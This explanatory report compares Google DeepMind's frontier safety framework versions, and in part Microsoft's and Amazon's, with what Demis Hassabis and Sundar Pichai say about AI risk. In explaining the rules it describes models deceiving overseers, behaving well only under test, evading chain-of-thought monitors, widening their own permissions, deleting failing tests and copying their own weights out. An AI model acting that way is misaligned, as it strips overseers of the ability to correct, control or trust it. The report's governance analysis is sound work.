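# How Google's, Microsoft's and Amazon's frontier AI safety frameworks compare with what their leaders say about AI risk

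## What the three frameworks are and how to compare them with a leader's words

A frontier safety framework is a company's published rules for testing its most capable AI models for severe risks and acting on the results. "Frontier" means at or near the limit of what current AI can do. The three frameworks are the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory; Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026); and Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework, published in 2025.

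Leaders of these companies also talk about AI risk in public, some of them in grave terms. Their speeches are not binding, whereas the frameworks set out what staff should test and when they should hold a model back, so the two may not agree. Any gap is most likely to concern AI systems that pursue unintended aims or escape human control, because companies developed such frameworks mainly to address people using AI to do harm.

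### How a framework works

Twelve companies had published frontier AI safety frameworks by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, the nonprofit evaluator that introduced the idea in 2023. The frameworks vary considerably in length and firmness, but most follow roughly the same sequence of steps. The case of a biological weapon illustrates these steps.

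The company first describes a route from the model to the harm, such as someone with no training in biology using a model as a tutor and ending up with a usable pathogen. Experts then look for the steps where people today usually fail, which Microsoft calls technical bottlenecks. These steps matter because a model that only repeats information already available in a library adds little danger.

The next element is the capability threshold, a described level of ability at which the company has to act. Amazon calls these Critical Capability Thresholds and sets the one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons at a model whose guidance would let a non-expert "reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon". Google has Critical Capability Levels for severe harm and, since April 2026, Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is significant but not severe. Microsoft keeps a list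 of tracked high-risk capabilities and rates models low, medium, high or critical. Models rated "high" or above get further review and safeguards.

The company runs evaluations to find out whether a model has reached the threshold. Some are automated question sets. Others are uplift studies, controlled trials in which one group attempts a task with the model's help and another without it. The difference in their results is the model's "uplift". Testers also have to get the model to perform as well as it can, since an attacker would. Microsoft may do this by training the model further on the dangerous skill, connecting it to tools, or running several copies as a team. Google adds alert thresholds slightly below its Critical Capability Levels, in case a model improves before the next full assessment.

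A model over the threshold needs safeguards. Security measures keep outsiders from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because a thief who has the weights can strip out the safety training. Deployment measures limit the harm people can do with the model. Staff train it to refuse dangerous requests, monitor its use and close abusive accounts. The company then estimates the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. For a model at a Critical Capability Level, Google also requires a safety case, a checkable written argument that the risk has fallen to an acceptable level. Someone with authority then approves or refuses the release.

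Crossing a threshold therefore seldom means a halt. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from an industry body for AI developers, distinguishes two kinds of threshold. At an "enabling capability threshold", a model could make extreme harm possible if released without extra safeguards. An "acceptable training or deployment threshold" determines whether the company may train or deploy the model at all. Most of the detail in the three companies' documents concerns the enabling kind. A company can announce that a model has reached a critical level and start selling it the same day without breaking its own rules, if it judges the safeguards good enough.

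### The Seoul promise and the versions since

All three companies promised to write such a document. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen AI developers had agreed to voluntary commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive copy of the text, lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft among them. The signatories agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they reduced it, to give examples of such situations, and to state what they would do if a model crossed a threshold. In the extreme case, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". They also accepted that it should be possible to tell whether a model has breached a threshold. Each was to publish its framework by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025.

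The signatories did not agree on which risks count as severe. Their text mentions "foreseeable use and misuse" but does not list dangers, so a company could technically keep its promise without mentioning AI that escapes control. Governments at the same summit were more specific. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations agreed to work on shared thresholds, with both help with chemical or biological weapons and AI that evades human oversight in mind.

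Google had published its first version four days before the Seoul announcement. Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the month of the French summit.

| Company | Versions of the framework |
|---|---|
| Google | 1.0 on 17 May 2024; 2.0 on 4 February 2025; 3.0 on 22 September 2025; 3.1 on 17 April 2026 |
| Microsoft | First version in February 2025; second in February 2026 |
| Amazon | First version in February 2025 |

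These appear to be all the versions. The version list on Google DeepMind's website still ended with 3.1 in July 2026. Amazon promised to review its framework at least once a year and update it "as necessary", and it seems to have published no new version since the first in February 2025. It may have kept that promise, since a review can end with no change, but an outsider cannot tell whether the review took place.

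The dates affect the comparison. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) had entries for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy, but not for loss of control. Microsoft added that a year later, in an update it ties to new rules in the European Union, California and New York. A warning from a Microsoft executive in mid-2025 should therefore be compared with the 2025 version rather than the one in force now.

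### Misuse, misalignment and loss of control

Misuse is harm that people do with an AI system, such as when a criminal has a model write code to attack a hospital's computers. Misalignment means that the system itself pursues aims its developers did not intend. For example, engineers might ask a model to make a program pass its tests, and the model might delete the failing tests without telling them. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a system. This could happen if a model copied itself to computers outside the company, where it would keep running after the original was switched off.

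These risks overlap. Misalignment is the usual explanation for how people might lose control of a model, but a misaligned model that engineers can quickly correct is an ordinary fault. Loss of control could also begin with misuse, if a thief ran a stolen model and could not stop it.

A company can write strict rules on misuse without addressing the other two, because much of the testing and many of the safeguards for misuse do not apply to them. An uplift study measures what a person can do with the model's help, but not what the model would do on its own. To assess that, testers need to know the model's propensities (what it tends to do) as well as its abilities. Propensities are harder to establish, since a model that recognises a test may behave well until the test is over. Closing an abusive user's account also does not help when the model itself causes the harm.

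It also matters when the rules apply. Someone who wants to misuse a model generally has to wait for its release or steal it, so a check before release can address most of that risk. But by then a misaligned model may already be writing code or running experiments inside the company that built it, and a framework that governs only public release doesn't cover that internal use. Google DeepMind makes this distinction explicitly. Its safeguards against misuse must be adequate before a model goes to outsiders, while its safeguards against misalignment must also be in place before "high-risk internal deployment", for example when staff use the model to build the company's own security systems.

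Frameworks across the industry are lopsided in the same way. METR found that the most common concerns in the twelve frameworks of December 2025 were biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI research automation (AI systems building better AI systems). Only Google, the South Korean internet company Naver and Elon Musk's xAI listed misalignment or loss of control by name. Microsoft has since done so too.

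All three frameworks cover the automation of AI research, but for different reasons, so its inclusion alone doesn't show a shared worry about control. Amazon justifies its threshold by saying that automation could speed progress towards models that pose greater weapons and hacking risks. Google puts research automation and misalignment in a single risk domain because it believes rapid automated progress could weaken society's ability to manage AI at all.

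### Whose words

At Google, the two people whose statements can be compared with the framework are Demis Hassabis, who cofounded DeepMind, and Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet. On 5 August 2026, Hassabis became chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, while Koray Kavukcuoglu took over the laboratory's daily operations (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Later news reports call Kavukcuoglu the laboratory's chief, which is right in substance, though Kavukcuoglu is formally a senior vice president who reports to Pichai. Google published all four versions of its framework while Hassabis ran the laboratory, so Hassabis's statements are the fairest match for the text, even though Kavukcuoglu now oversees the Gemini models to which the company applies it.

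Microsoft's most prominent speaker on AI risk is Mustafa Suleyman, its AI chief and another cofounder of DeepMind. Amazon's chief executive is Andy Jassy. According to eWeek's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life*, under Jassy, senior vice president Peter DeSantis has been in charge of Amazon's foundation models since December 2025, and Pieter Abbeel leads its frontier model research. Foundation models are the large general-purpose models on which the company builds products.

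### Five questions for judging the fit

Five questions about substance are a better way to compare a framework with a leader's words than tone is. Comparing tone would be of little use because lawyers and policy staff write frameworks in flat language whatever the chief executive thinks.

1. Does the company name the risk? An entry among the risks it undertakes to track counts for much more than a mention in the introduction.
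2. Is there a threshold? Without one, no result of any test can oblige the company to do anything.
3. Is there a test? A threshold that nobody knows how to measure may never register as crossed.
4. What follows when a model reaches the threshold? The answer can range from a further meeting to a stop on development, and it may cover public release only or use inside the company as well.
5. Who decides? A named officer or committee can later be held to a decision in a way that "the appropriate governance function", Google's phrase, cannot.

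The last four closely match the companies' promises in Seoul to define thresholds, check models against them, set out a process for a breach and assign responsibility. So the companies have already accepted this standard. Naming the risk has to come first because the Seoul text left the choice of risks open.

Outside reviewers have found that companies' frameworks share many of the same weaknesses. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores twelve of them and concludes that vague commitments make it hard to predict what a company will decide or to establish afterwards whether it kept its word. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would score 54%, triple the current median. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds that the fuller frameworks from Google DeepMind and four other developers still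 have "weak teeth" and sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear decision authority. A low mark on one of the five questions may therefore reflect industry habits as much as the attitude of a company's leaders, so each company's framework is best compared with the other two as well as with its own leaders' words.

A framework can fall short of a leader's statements, match them or go further. It falls short if the leader describes a danger as serious but the framework has no threshold for it, or has a threshold with no test or consequence attached. It matches them if it has rules of comparable weight for the dangers the leader stresses. It goes further if it has binding rules on a danger that the company's leaders seldom raise or tend to play down. A match does not show that a company's models are safe. If its leaders rarely speak of misalignment and its framework omits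 it, the two are consistent, but that may not make its models any less dangerous.

The first of these results also depends on timing. Microsoft confines its list to capabilities that it believes could emerge "over the short-to-medium term" and leaves longer-term or more speculative ones to research. An executive who fears a loss of control decades from now could sign a framework with no rule against it without contradicting themselves. The omission is much harder to explain if the executive expects the danger within a few years.

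## What Demis Hassabis and Sundar Pichai say about the danger of advanced AI

Demis Hassabis and Sundar Pichai both say that AI could cause a catastrophe, and both are optimistic that people will avoid one. Hassabis's optimism depends on more research, more time and outside testing of the most capable models, while Pichai's depends more on people cooperating as the danger becomes clear. Hassabis has also spoken repeatedly about losing control of AI systems, so his statements are more useful to compare with Google's framework.

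Statements like these can mix up four things: how likely a catastrophe is, how bad it would be, how soon it could come and what people should do about it. Someone may want strict rules against a disaster they think improbable if it would kill everyone, or may think a likely disaster is so far off that nothing needs doing yet.

### How likely and how bad

Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, announced on 30 May 2023 in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The signatories agreed that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This leaves little doubt that Hassabis thinks an AI catastrophe could be severe enough to cause extinction. But the statement gives no probability or date. It also doesn't specify whether the cause would be people misusing AI or AI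 systems escaping control, so it is weak evidence of concern about misalignment in particular.

Several of Hassabis's senior colleagues signed too, including Shane Legg, another DeepMind cofounder, and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google. Pichai is not among the signatories listed on the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* page. His absence is weak evidence of his views, since the head of a listed company can have legal and commercial reasons for not signing.

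In the summer of 2025, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked both men about their "p(doom)", AI researchers' slang for the chance that AI destroys civilisation. Hassabis declined to give a number in July because it would "imply a level of precision that is not there", according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*. He called the chance "definitely non-zero" and "probably non-negligible", which he found "pretty sobering". He would not be more precise because nobody knows what the technology will be able to do, how fast it will take off or how controllable it will be. He
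 said some of the problems may turn out easier than researchers expect, and others harder.

"Non-negligible" is the informative part of this answer, since almost anything has a non-zero chance of happening. Hassabis thinks the chance is big enough to affect what people should do now. But the word could describe a 2% chance or a 40% one, and those might justify very different precautions. Not inventing a figure is honest when there is no good way to calculate one, but without a figure, outsiders can't tell how much precaution Hassabis would consider enough.

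Pichai had also avoided giving a number a month earlier, after Fridman offered 10% as a personal estimate, but Pichai's wording was stronger than Hassabis's. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*, the Google chief executive is optimistic about the outcome but thinks "the underlying risk is actually pretty high". Pichai seems to use "underlying" to mean the danger before people respond to it, and expects the response to reduce it. Hassabis's "non-negligible" sounds more like an overall estimate that already allows for that response. The two phrases therefore don't show that Pichai is more worried than Hassabis.

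### Bad actors and systems that slip out of control

Fridman also asked Hassabis which was the bigger worry, people abusing AI or an AI system deceiving its makers and escaping. Hassabis said the two "operate over different timescales and they're equally important to address".

The nearer problem is misuse by individuals or rogue states, who could use a general-purpose technology to do harm. Hassabis favours open science, but he had not heard a clear way to keep powerful systems from them while giving everyone else full access. The other problem, the risk of misalignment and loss of control, grows as AI systems act more autonomously and approach artificial general intelligence (AGI). Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. As systems approach that point, developers have to make sure that they "stick to what we want them to do" and remain under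 control.

Hassabis added that misuse and misalignment are connected. AI could help give early warning of someone preparing a biological or nuclear attack, but only if that AI is itself reliable. On this view, a company can't deal with misuse first and leave misalignment for later, because some of its defences against misuse will depend on models it can trust.

Speaking to the BBC at an AI summit in Delhi in February 2026, Hassabis named the same two major risks, malicious users and humans losing control of AI systems, and called for urgent research into the threats from AI (Malay Mail, 2026).

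Hassabis gave a fuller account in a personal essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July 2026. He lists the dangers roughly in order of arrival. He says cybersecurity problems are already here, and nuclear and biological threats "may soon emerge". The need for "robust safeguards to maintain control of increasingly agentic, recursively self-improving systems" is "on the horizon". Agentic systems carry out tasks on their own, and recursively self-improving ones build better versions of themselves, which is the end point of automating AI research. The essay therefore treats these two problems together, as Google's framework does.

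The essay's list of risks covers control only in that one sentence, but "on the horizon" probably doesn't mean that control matters less. In the 2025 interview, Hassabis called the two problems equally important and separated them only by timing.

At a summit in Dublin on 14 October 2026, Hassabis called recent hacks by AI agents "early warning shots". He said today's systems were not yet powerful enough to cause major damage, but bigger hacks could come within a year or two if security did not catch up, according to The News International's *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'* (2026). He had used nearly the same phrase in May about Mythos, an Anthropic model with a striking ability to find and exploit software flaws, and in July about AI-driven cyber risks generally. The October remark relates more closely to control of AI, because The News International's *Google DeepMind chief warns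 AI hacks are just the beginning* (2026) describes the incidents behind it as mostly "rogue behaviour by AI agents", not crimes by people who used AI as a tool.

Pichai did not divide up the danger in this way. Fridman asked him about AGI, and the still more capable systems that might follow it, destroying civilisation. Pichai talked about how powerful the technology is and did not discuss deception, misuse or control. Elsewhere in that part of the conversation, he raised the concrete problem of AI-generated video and how people will tell what is real. So "pretty high" is a judgement about catastrophe in general and probably shouldn't be read as a statement about misalignment.

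### How soon

Hassabis's forecast for AGI has barely changed. In July 2025 he gave it a 50% chance by 2030, according to *Timeline for AGI* (2025), a blog's summary of a clip from the Fridman interview. Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reports that in May 2026 he still broadly expected AGI around 2030 but now thought 2029 possible. He also described the coming year of AI agents as "a little bit like a practice run". The July essay describes AGI as "probably only a few short years away".

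The language has become more urgent, partly because a fixed date is getting closer. In an August 2026 memo, Hassabis told staff, "I feel it is close at hand" (Axios, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, 2026). In September he again put AGI a few years away, at a summit in Scotland where King Charles warned AI leaders of existential dangers. The summit produced no commitments, as Stan (2026) reported in *We will not lose control of our destiny*.

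Hassabis expects some dangers that don't require AGI to arrive sooner. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), an interview about the essay, he estimated that in 18 months, open-source models that no government controls could have serious cyber capabilities, and far graver biological and nuclear ones. He stressed that the big laboratories' own future models would bring risks too. The 18-month estimate does not cover loss of control of an AI system, which Hassabis ties to autonomy and to AGI. What follows AGI was described as "uncharted territory" in a World Economic Forum discussion at Davos.

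Pichai's timeline is only slightly longer. In June 2025 he guessed that AGI would arrive a little after 2030. He added that it hardly matters whether the technology is called AGI by then, because by 2030 "we'll be dealing with the consequences of that progress" in a big way, including harmful ones.

Neither Hassabis nor Pichai thinks AGI is far off, so Google would have trouble defending a gap in its rules by saying the danger is distant.

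### What should be done

Neither man wants to abandon the technology. Hassabis told Fridman that without something like AI on the way, "I would be really worried for humanity", given climate change, ageing and limited resources. Pichai agreed with Fridman that any estimate of doom with AI should be compared with an estimate of doom without it. This is a fair argument against stopping for good, but a weaker one against going slowly. A few years' delay would only postpone most of the benefits, although it would harm people who could have been cured in those years.

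From there the two men reason differently. Pichai draws on his experience of running a large organisation, which he says can achieve almost anything once everyone's incentives are aligned. Humanity is very hard to organise that way. But if the chance of doom were really high, he argued, everyone would at some point want to prevent it, and people would make more progress against it. He called this a "self-modulating aspect" of the risk, meaning that the danger prompts people to reduce it.

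This could well hold for a danger that grows slowly and in plain view, and Hassabis's warning shots might set off the response Pichai has in mind. But the argument holds only if people recognise the danger in time, agree on what to do, and act faster than the danger grows. The first condition is especially hard to meet with misalignment, because a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test may give little warning.

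At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Hassabis told Axios (2025) that AI becomes harder to keep safe the more it turns into a race, and that rules work only if most nations agree to them. Getting that agreement seemed "very difficult for the world to do", he said, citing climate change, where recognising the danger has not been enough to make countries act together.

Hassabis disagrees most sharply with Pichai's argument in his July 2026 essay, although he does not mention Pichai. He is confident that people can solve the technical problems, but "only if we give ourselves the time and space" to do so. He adds, "Currently, as a field and as a wider society, we aren't doing that." He says progress is "outpacing our understanding of the technology" because of commercial and geopolitical competition.

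Hassabis's remedies have become more specific over time. In July 2025 he mainly called for more research, with perhaps ten times as much effort going into defining and reducing the risks. He also hoped the final steps to AGI might happen in an international scientific collaboration like CERN, the European physics laboratory. By June 2026, in a conversation published by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), he was worried about a "race to the bottom" among laboratories and proposed "smart regulation" to address it.

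The essay turns this into a proposal for an American standards body, modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government oversight. It would work roughly like this:

1. The body sets benchmarks, and any model that scores high enough on them counts as "Frontier-class", whether it is open or closed and whatever country it comes from.
2. Developers voluntarily hand over such models for review up to 30 days before release.
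3. Testers look for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology. They also check whether AI agents try to get around their safety guardrails or show "signs of deception".
4. The body gradually builds its own secret tests, so that developers can't tune their models to pass.
5. Once the process has proved reliable, a model has to pass before anyone can deploy it in the United States.

The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories if the danger seemed serious enough. Hassabis has separately said he would support a pause under certain conditions. The industry would probably provide most of the money because, Hassabis argues, expert staff and computing power are expensive. He told Axios that the body should ideally be running before the end of 2026.

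The plan includes tests for deception, but it has a weakness on misalignment because the review comes just before release. Hassabis proposes no outside check on a self-improving system while it is at work inside the laboratory that built it. For that period, the essay recommends cybersecurity, vetting key staff and funding enough safety research.

### Tone and substance

In a policy essay, Hassabis writes of "the foothills of the singularity", the singularity being a point beyond which technological change becomes too fast to foresee. Pichai, answering a podcaster off the cuff, introduced p(doom) as a conversation that "pops up once in a while" in Google's office kitchens. Some of the contrast comes from these different settings. In August 2026, both men wrote to staff about Google DeepMind's reorganisation, in memos that Axios described as upbeat.

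In May 2026 Hassabis told Axios that he chose his graver phrases to provoke more urgency, among governments for instance. They may therefore be partly advocacy, though it would be odd for him to campaign for urgency about a danger he did not believe in.

Outside reviewers have mostly made the opposite criticism. The Future of Life Institute, using evidence gathered up to early June 2026, concluded that "reassuring public messaging" from leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' commercial conduct and lobbying. It also found that five Google DeepMind staff members, but none of its leaders, had signed an October 2025 open letter calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public supports it. Hassabis's decision not to sign is at least consistent with the essay, which argues for building AGI under supervision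 rather than banning it. He also spoke in Dublin of balancing regulation against opportunity, according to The Irish Times' *AI systems should adopt safety lessons from nuclear industry* (2026).

Hassabis and Pichai hold similar views on how severe the danger is and when it could arrive, and neither will put a number on its likelihood. They disagree mainly about whether the world will respond without much pushing. If Pichai is right that it will, Google's own framework is one safeguard among many that will appear as they become necessary. Hassabis thinks competition is holding those other safeguards back, which would mean that more depends on what each laboratory requires of itself.

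### What their words would lead one to expect in Google's framework

Most of these expectations come from Hassabis. Pichai's remarks are too general to support any of them except the one about timing.

- **A named risk.** Misalignment or loss of control should appear among the dangers that Google undertakes to track, with rules about as strong as those for misuse.
- **A threshold tied to AI research automation**, since Hassabis links the control problem to systems that improve themselves.
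- **Tests for deception** and for attempts to get around safeguards, as well as tests of ability.
- **Rules on internal deployment**, which is where a self-improving system would first be at work.
- **Rules in force now**, given that both men expect AGI by about 2030 or shortly afterwards.
- **A way to slow down or stop**, and some part for testers from outside the company.

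## Google's rules on misalignment, clause by clause

Google has changed its rules on misalignment in every version of its framework. The May 2024 version had none. Since April 2026, the framework has included a threshold for models that might undermine human control and a process to follow when a model reaches it, but this threshold ranks below those for weapons and hacking.

### 2024: autonomy as a kind of misuse

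Version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's framework covered four domains: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research. A model would reach the autonomy threshold by acquiring resources on its own and using them to "run and sustain additional copies of itself" on rented hardware. That is close to loss of control, because engineers would struggle to shut down a model that did this against their wishes.

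But Google defined the domain as the *misuse* of such models. It said the activity would be especially hard to contain if someone misused the model or if well-equipped bad actors supported it. Google also treated AI research automation as a misuse risk that could put powerful systems into malicious hands.

The framework mentioned "misaligned AI" only under future work, as one of three possible additions. Google wrote that systems "acting adversarially against humans" might require new tests and safeguards. It had some reason to wait, since it believed that the models of the day did not yet pose the risks in the framework. Google DeepMind (2024) also presented the framework as a complement to its alignment research, which trains models to act in line with human values. Dividing the work this way is sensible up to a point, but a company also needs rules for cases where alignment research fails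 to stop a model from going wrong.

### February 2025: deceptive alignment

In version 2.0, Google DeepMind removed the autonomy domain. It explained in a footnote that a new section on misalignment covered most of the advanced risk, and that autonomy as a misuse problem needed no heightened deployment safeguards.

The new section covered "deceptive alignment", which Google defined as the risk that AI systems "purposefully undermine human control". Google did not say how likely this was. The section's two thresholds concerned instrumental reasoning, the ability to work out which steps serve a goal. For example, a model with an unintended goal might reason that engineers will retrain it if they notice the goal, and so behave well while they are watching.

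- **Instrumental Reasoning Level 1.** The model has enough situational awareness and stealth that, without extra safeguards, "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Stealth here means the ability to get around basic oversight. Google's answer was an automated monitor that reads the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it answers or acts.
- **Instrumental Reasoning Level 2.** The model is capable enough that Google cannot rule out the same danger even while it monitors the model's outputs. Google had no answer yet and listed this as "future work".

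The monitor depends on the model doing its dangerous reasoning in text the monitor can read. Level 2 marked the point where that stops being true. Google DeepMind said in *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), which announced the new version, that it did not expect monitoring to stay sufficient if models became much better at this kind of reasoning.

Version 2.0 also called for a safety case showing that the risk would be low *even if the model were trying* to undermine control. Developers could argue either that the model was incapable of this or that the monitor would catch it. The second argument required the monitor to have passed a "control evaluation", in which testers attack the safeguards to see whether they hold. If neither argument worked, the model would be at Level 2.

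This is the most demanding passage on misalignment in any of the four versions, because it does not rely on the model having good intentions. But it fell short of a commitment, because Google introduced it as the form it expected its approach to take in future.

### September 2025: "illustrative only"

Google presented version 3.0 as progress on misalignment. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote that the company had expanded the framework to address models that might interfere with operators' ability to "direct, modify or shut down their operations". Axios covered the change under the headline *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025).

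The section on misalignment had become weaker. Google DeepMind kept both instrumental reasoning levels but called the section "illustrative only". It had called monitoring "an effective mitigation" in February but now called it "one possible mitigation", and it removed the passage on safety cases and control evaluations. Google left misalignment off its list of identified risk domains because its approach was still exploratory, and it set no criteria for when the risk would be acceptable. Google would not have had to do anything if a model reached both levels.

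Google strengthened its rules on AI research automation. It moved the subject out of the misuse section and acknowledged that models able to speed up AI research might also be better at undermining human control. It then required safety cases for large internal deployments of such models as well as for public releases. Flynn and colleagues explained that such a model might act without direction, and that developers would probably build it into how they make and deploy AI.

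By late 2025, Google's firm commitments on misalignment were in the rules on AI research, not in the section with misalignment in its title.

### April 2026: the Stealth and Situational Awareness level

In version 3.1, Google DeepMind merged machine learning research and development (ML R&D) and misalignment into one domain, "ML R&D and Misalignment". It dropped both instrumental reasoning levels and added a Tracked Capability Level for stealth and situational awareness.

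The definition has almost the same wording as the old Instrumental Reasoning Level 1. A model reaches the new level when it can discover and use relevant details of its setting, and get around basic oversight, well enough that Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control" without additional safeguards. For example, a coding model might notice that one of its tools keeps no logs and use that tool to give itself wider permissions. It would need situational awareness to notice the missing logs and stealth to take advantage of them.

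The words "cannot rule out" make this a cautious threshold. A model reaches it if testers cannot rule out that it could undermine control, even if they haven't shown that it could.

The same words also make it hard for outsiders to check whether a model has reached the level. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls the definition "notably vague" and says it is unclear which evaluations would settle the question. The commentator considers this level arguably the most important of the tracked levels to get right. Google promises "early warning evaluations" of how close a model is to the level, so there must be some test. But two teams could run it and disagree about whether the result rules anything out.

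Once a model reaches the level, the process runs roughly as follows:

1. Staff develop safeguards. These may include limiting what the model can access, monitoring it, auditing it and training it further to behave as intended.
2. They assess the residual risk, considering how the safeguards perform in tests and what the model tends to do, as well as what it is able to do.
3. A governance body reviews the assessment. Google may not release the model, or put it to high-risk internal use, until that body accepts the residual risk.
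4. If internal use would be unacceptable without additional safeguards, Google applies them. Its example is monitoring the chain of thought in high-risk deployments.
5. Staff repeat the assessment periodically.

Internal use counts as "high-risk" if it could "enable severe threat scenarios", and automating AI research is one of Google's examples. Version 3.0 applied its internal rules to "large scale" deployments instead. The new test is probably better, since a few engineers who let a model write access controls may create more danger than thousands who use it to draft emails. It also gives Google more discretion, because deciding which uses are risky takes more judgment than counting users.

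Google can also accept the risk without adding safeguards if it judges that the model is "very unlikely" to have the propensities that would make misalignment dangerous. This exception is awkward because a model reaches the level by being good at recognising its situation and evading oversight, and both abilities make its good behaviour in tests less informative. The version 2.0 safety case would have avoided this problem by assuming that the model was hostile.

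### What the level lacks beside a critical one

A Tracked Capability Level triggers fewer duties than a Critical Capability Level. Within the merged domain, the difference looks like this:

| Provision | Stealth and Situational Awareness (tracked) | AI research levels (critical) |
|---|---|---|
| Alert threshold | None | Set slightly below the level |
| Safety case | Not required | Required |
| Recommended security level | None | Level 3 or 4 |
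| Telling governments | No provision | Google "aims" to share information if the model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety |
| Review before release and high-risk internal use | Required | Required |

The missing alert threshold is perhaps the least serious of these gaps. Google's early warning evaluations also cover tracked levels, so its staff may well notice when a model is approaching one. But nothing requires them to prepare a response plan before the model reaches it.

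Google requires a safety case for a model that helps build weapons, but not for one that might evade oversight. Without a safety case, the decision rests on a residual risk assessment, which can draw on the same evidence but doesn't have to set out an argument that others can check.

The lack of a security level matters because, as Google notes in its section on AI research, security protects not only against thieves but also against "the risk of the model exfiltrating itself", which means copying its own weights to computers elsewhere. A stealthy model that knows where it is running is the most likely to do this. For such a model, Google asks only whether the security already in place is adequate. One way to answer is to compare it with the security around similar models, so Google could pass even if the whole industry protected such models poorly.

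### The two levels for AI research automation

The critical levels in the merged domain are about what a model can contribute to AI research. Google has defined them differently over time:

| Version | Acceleration | Full automation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Could significantly speed up research at a leading laboratory, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress | Could automate the whole AI research pipeline at a fraction of the cost of human labour |
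| 2.0 | Can speed up AI progress substantially, or has done so, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | Can automate the whole pipeline at a competitive cost |
| 3.0 and 3.1 | "Has been used to accelerate AI development", with progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | Can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" working on AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost |

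Google's framework no longer gives numbers for the acceleration level. They were only examples, but they gave outsiders a rough idea of how much acceleration Google had in mind. Without them, "substantially" could mean 30% faster or five times faster.

The change of tense matters more. In 2024 a model reached the level if it *could* speed up research. Since September 2025 it reaches the level only when someone *has used* it to do so and progress has sped up as a result. The change is understandable given Google's reasoning on measurement. For weapons and hacking, Google has to allow for outsiders who try harder than its testers to draw out a model's abilities. It doesn't expect anyone to put much more effort into AI research than it does, so it can look at its own rate of progress instead of guessing from test scores.

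A record of actual progress is better evidence than a benchmark, but it comes late. By the time a company can measure the acceleration, it has been using the model in its research for some time. The alert threshold below the level is supposed to give earlier warning. How much earlier depends on where Google sets the threshold, and Google has not published a figure in the framework.

For security, Google uses a five-level scale from RAND, an American research organisation. Models at the misuse thresholds get "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's second level with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals. Google recommends level 3 for a model that accelerates AI research, because a thief with the weights could quickly develop still more powerful systems, and the effects on society's ability to govern AI might last. Level 3 protection may include preventing any one person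 from accessing the weights alone. Google doesn't recommend a higher level because it expects the acceleration to come from many models integrated into a company's work, which would make the weights alone less useful to a thief.

For full automation, Google recommends level 4, which may add isolated weights and better-protected data centres. Google warns that someone with such a model and enough computing power could quickly reach far more dangerous capabilities, which "could be catastrophic" without an effective defence. This language is as grave as anything Hassabis has said in public. Google adds that the recommendation will work only if the whole industry adopts level 4.

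These are the framework's strictest security recommendations, and they apply to the danger that Hassabis links to control, but most of the reasoning behind them is still about theft. Google gave a small sign of a wider concern in version 3.0, when it added a parenthesis to its description of who gains from unrestricted access to such a model, making it "an actor (or AI systems)".

### A promotion or a demotion?

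In its change log, Google describes the merger as incorporating an "exploratory" domain into a combined one with its own process for mitigating and accepting risk. This suggests that Google has given misalignment a higher status, and a comparison with version 3.0 supports that reading. Google now lists misalignment among its identified domains. It has also replaced a monitor that "may be applied" with safeguards that "will be applied" if the assessment finds the risk unacceptable. Google cannot release a model at the level, or give it high-risk internal work, without a review. The GovAI commentator welcomes tracked levels in general because they start risk management before a model becomes critically dangerous.

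In version 3.0, Google called Instrumental Reasoning Level 1 a Critical Capability Level but did not require a safety case, a security level or a review for it. Moving it down a rank therefore removed none of these protections.

The change to Google's misalignment threshold can be read as a demotion, because Google kept the wording nearly intact but now associates it with less harm. Critical levels are for "severe" harm, and in version 3.0 Google wrote that misaligned agents which become hard to control would pose "a risk of severe harm". In version 3.1, tracked levels are for harm that is "significant but not severe". In a note added to the Flynn post in April 2026, Google describes them as a way to spot "potential less extreme risks" sooner. According to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026), the new version has five critical levels and two tracked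 ones. None of the five critical levels is defined by a model's ability to escape oversight.

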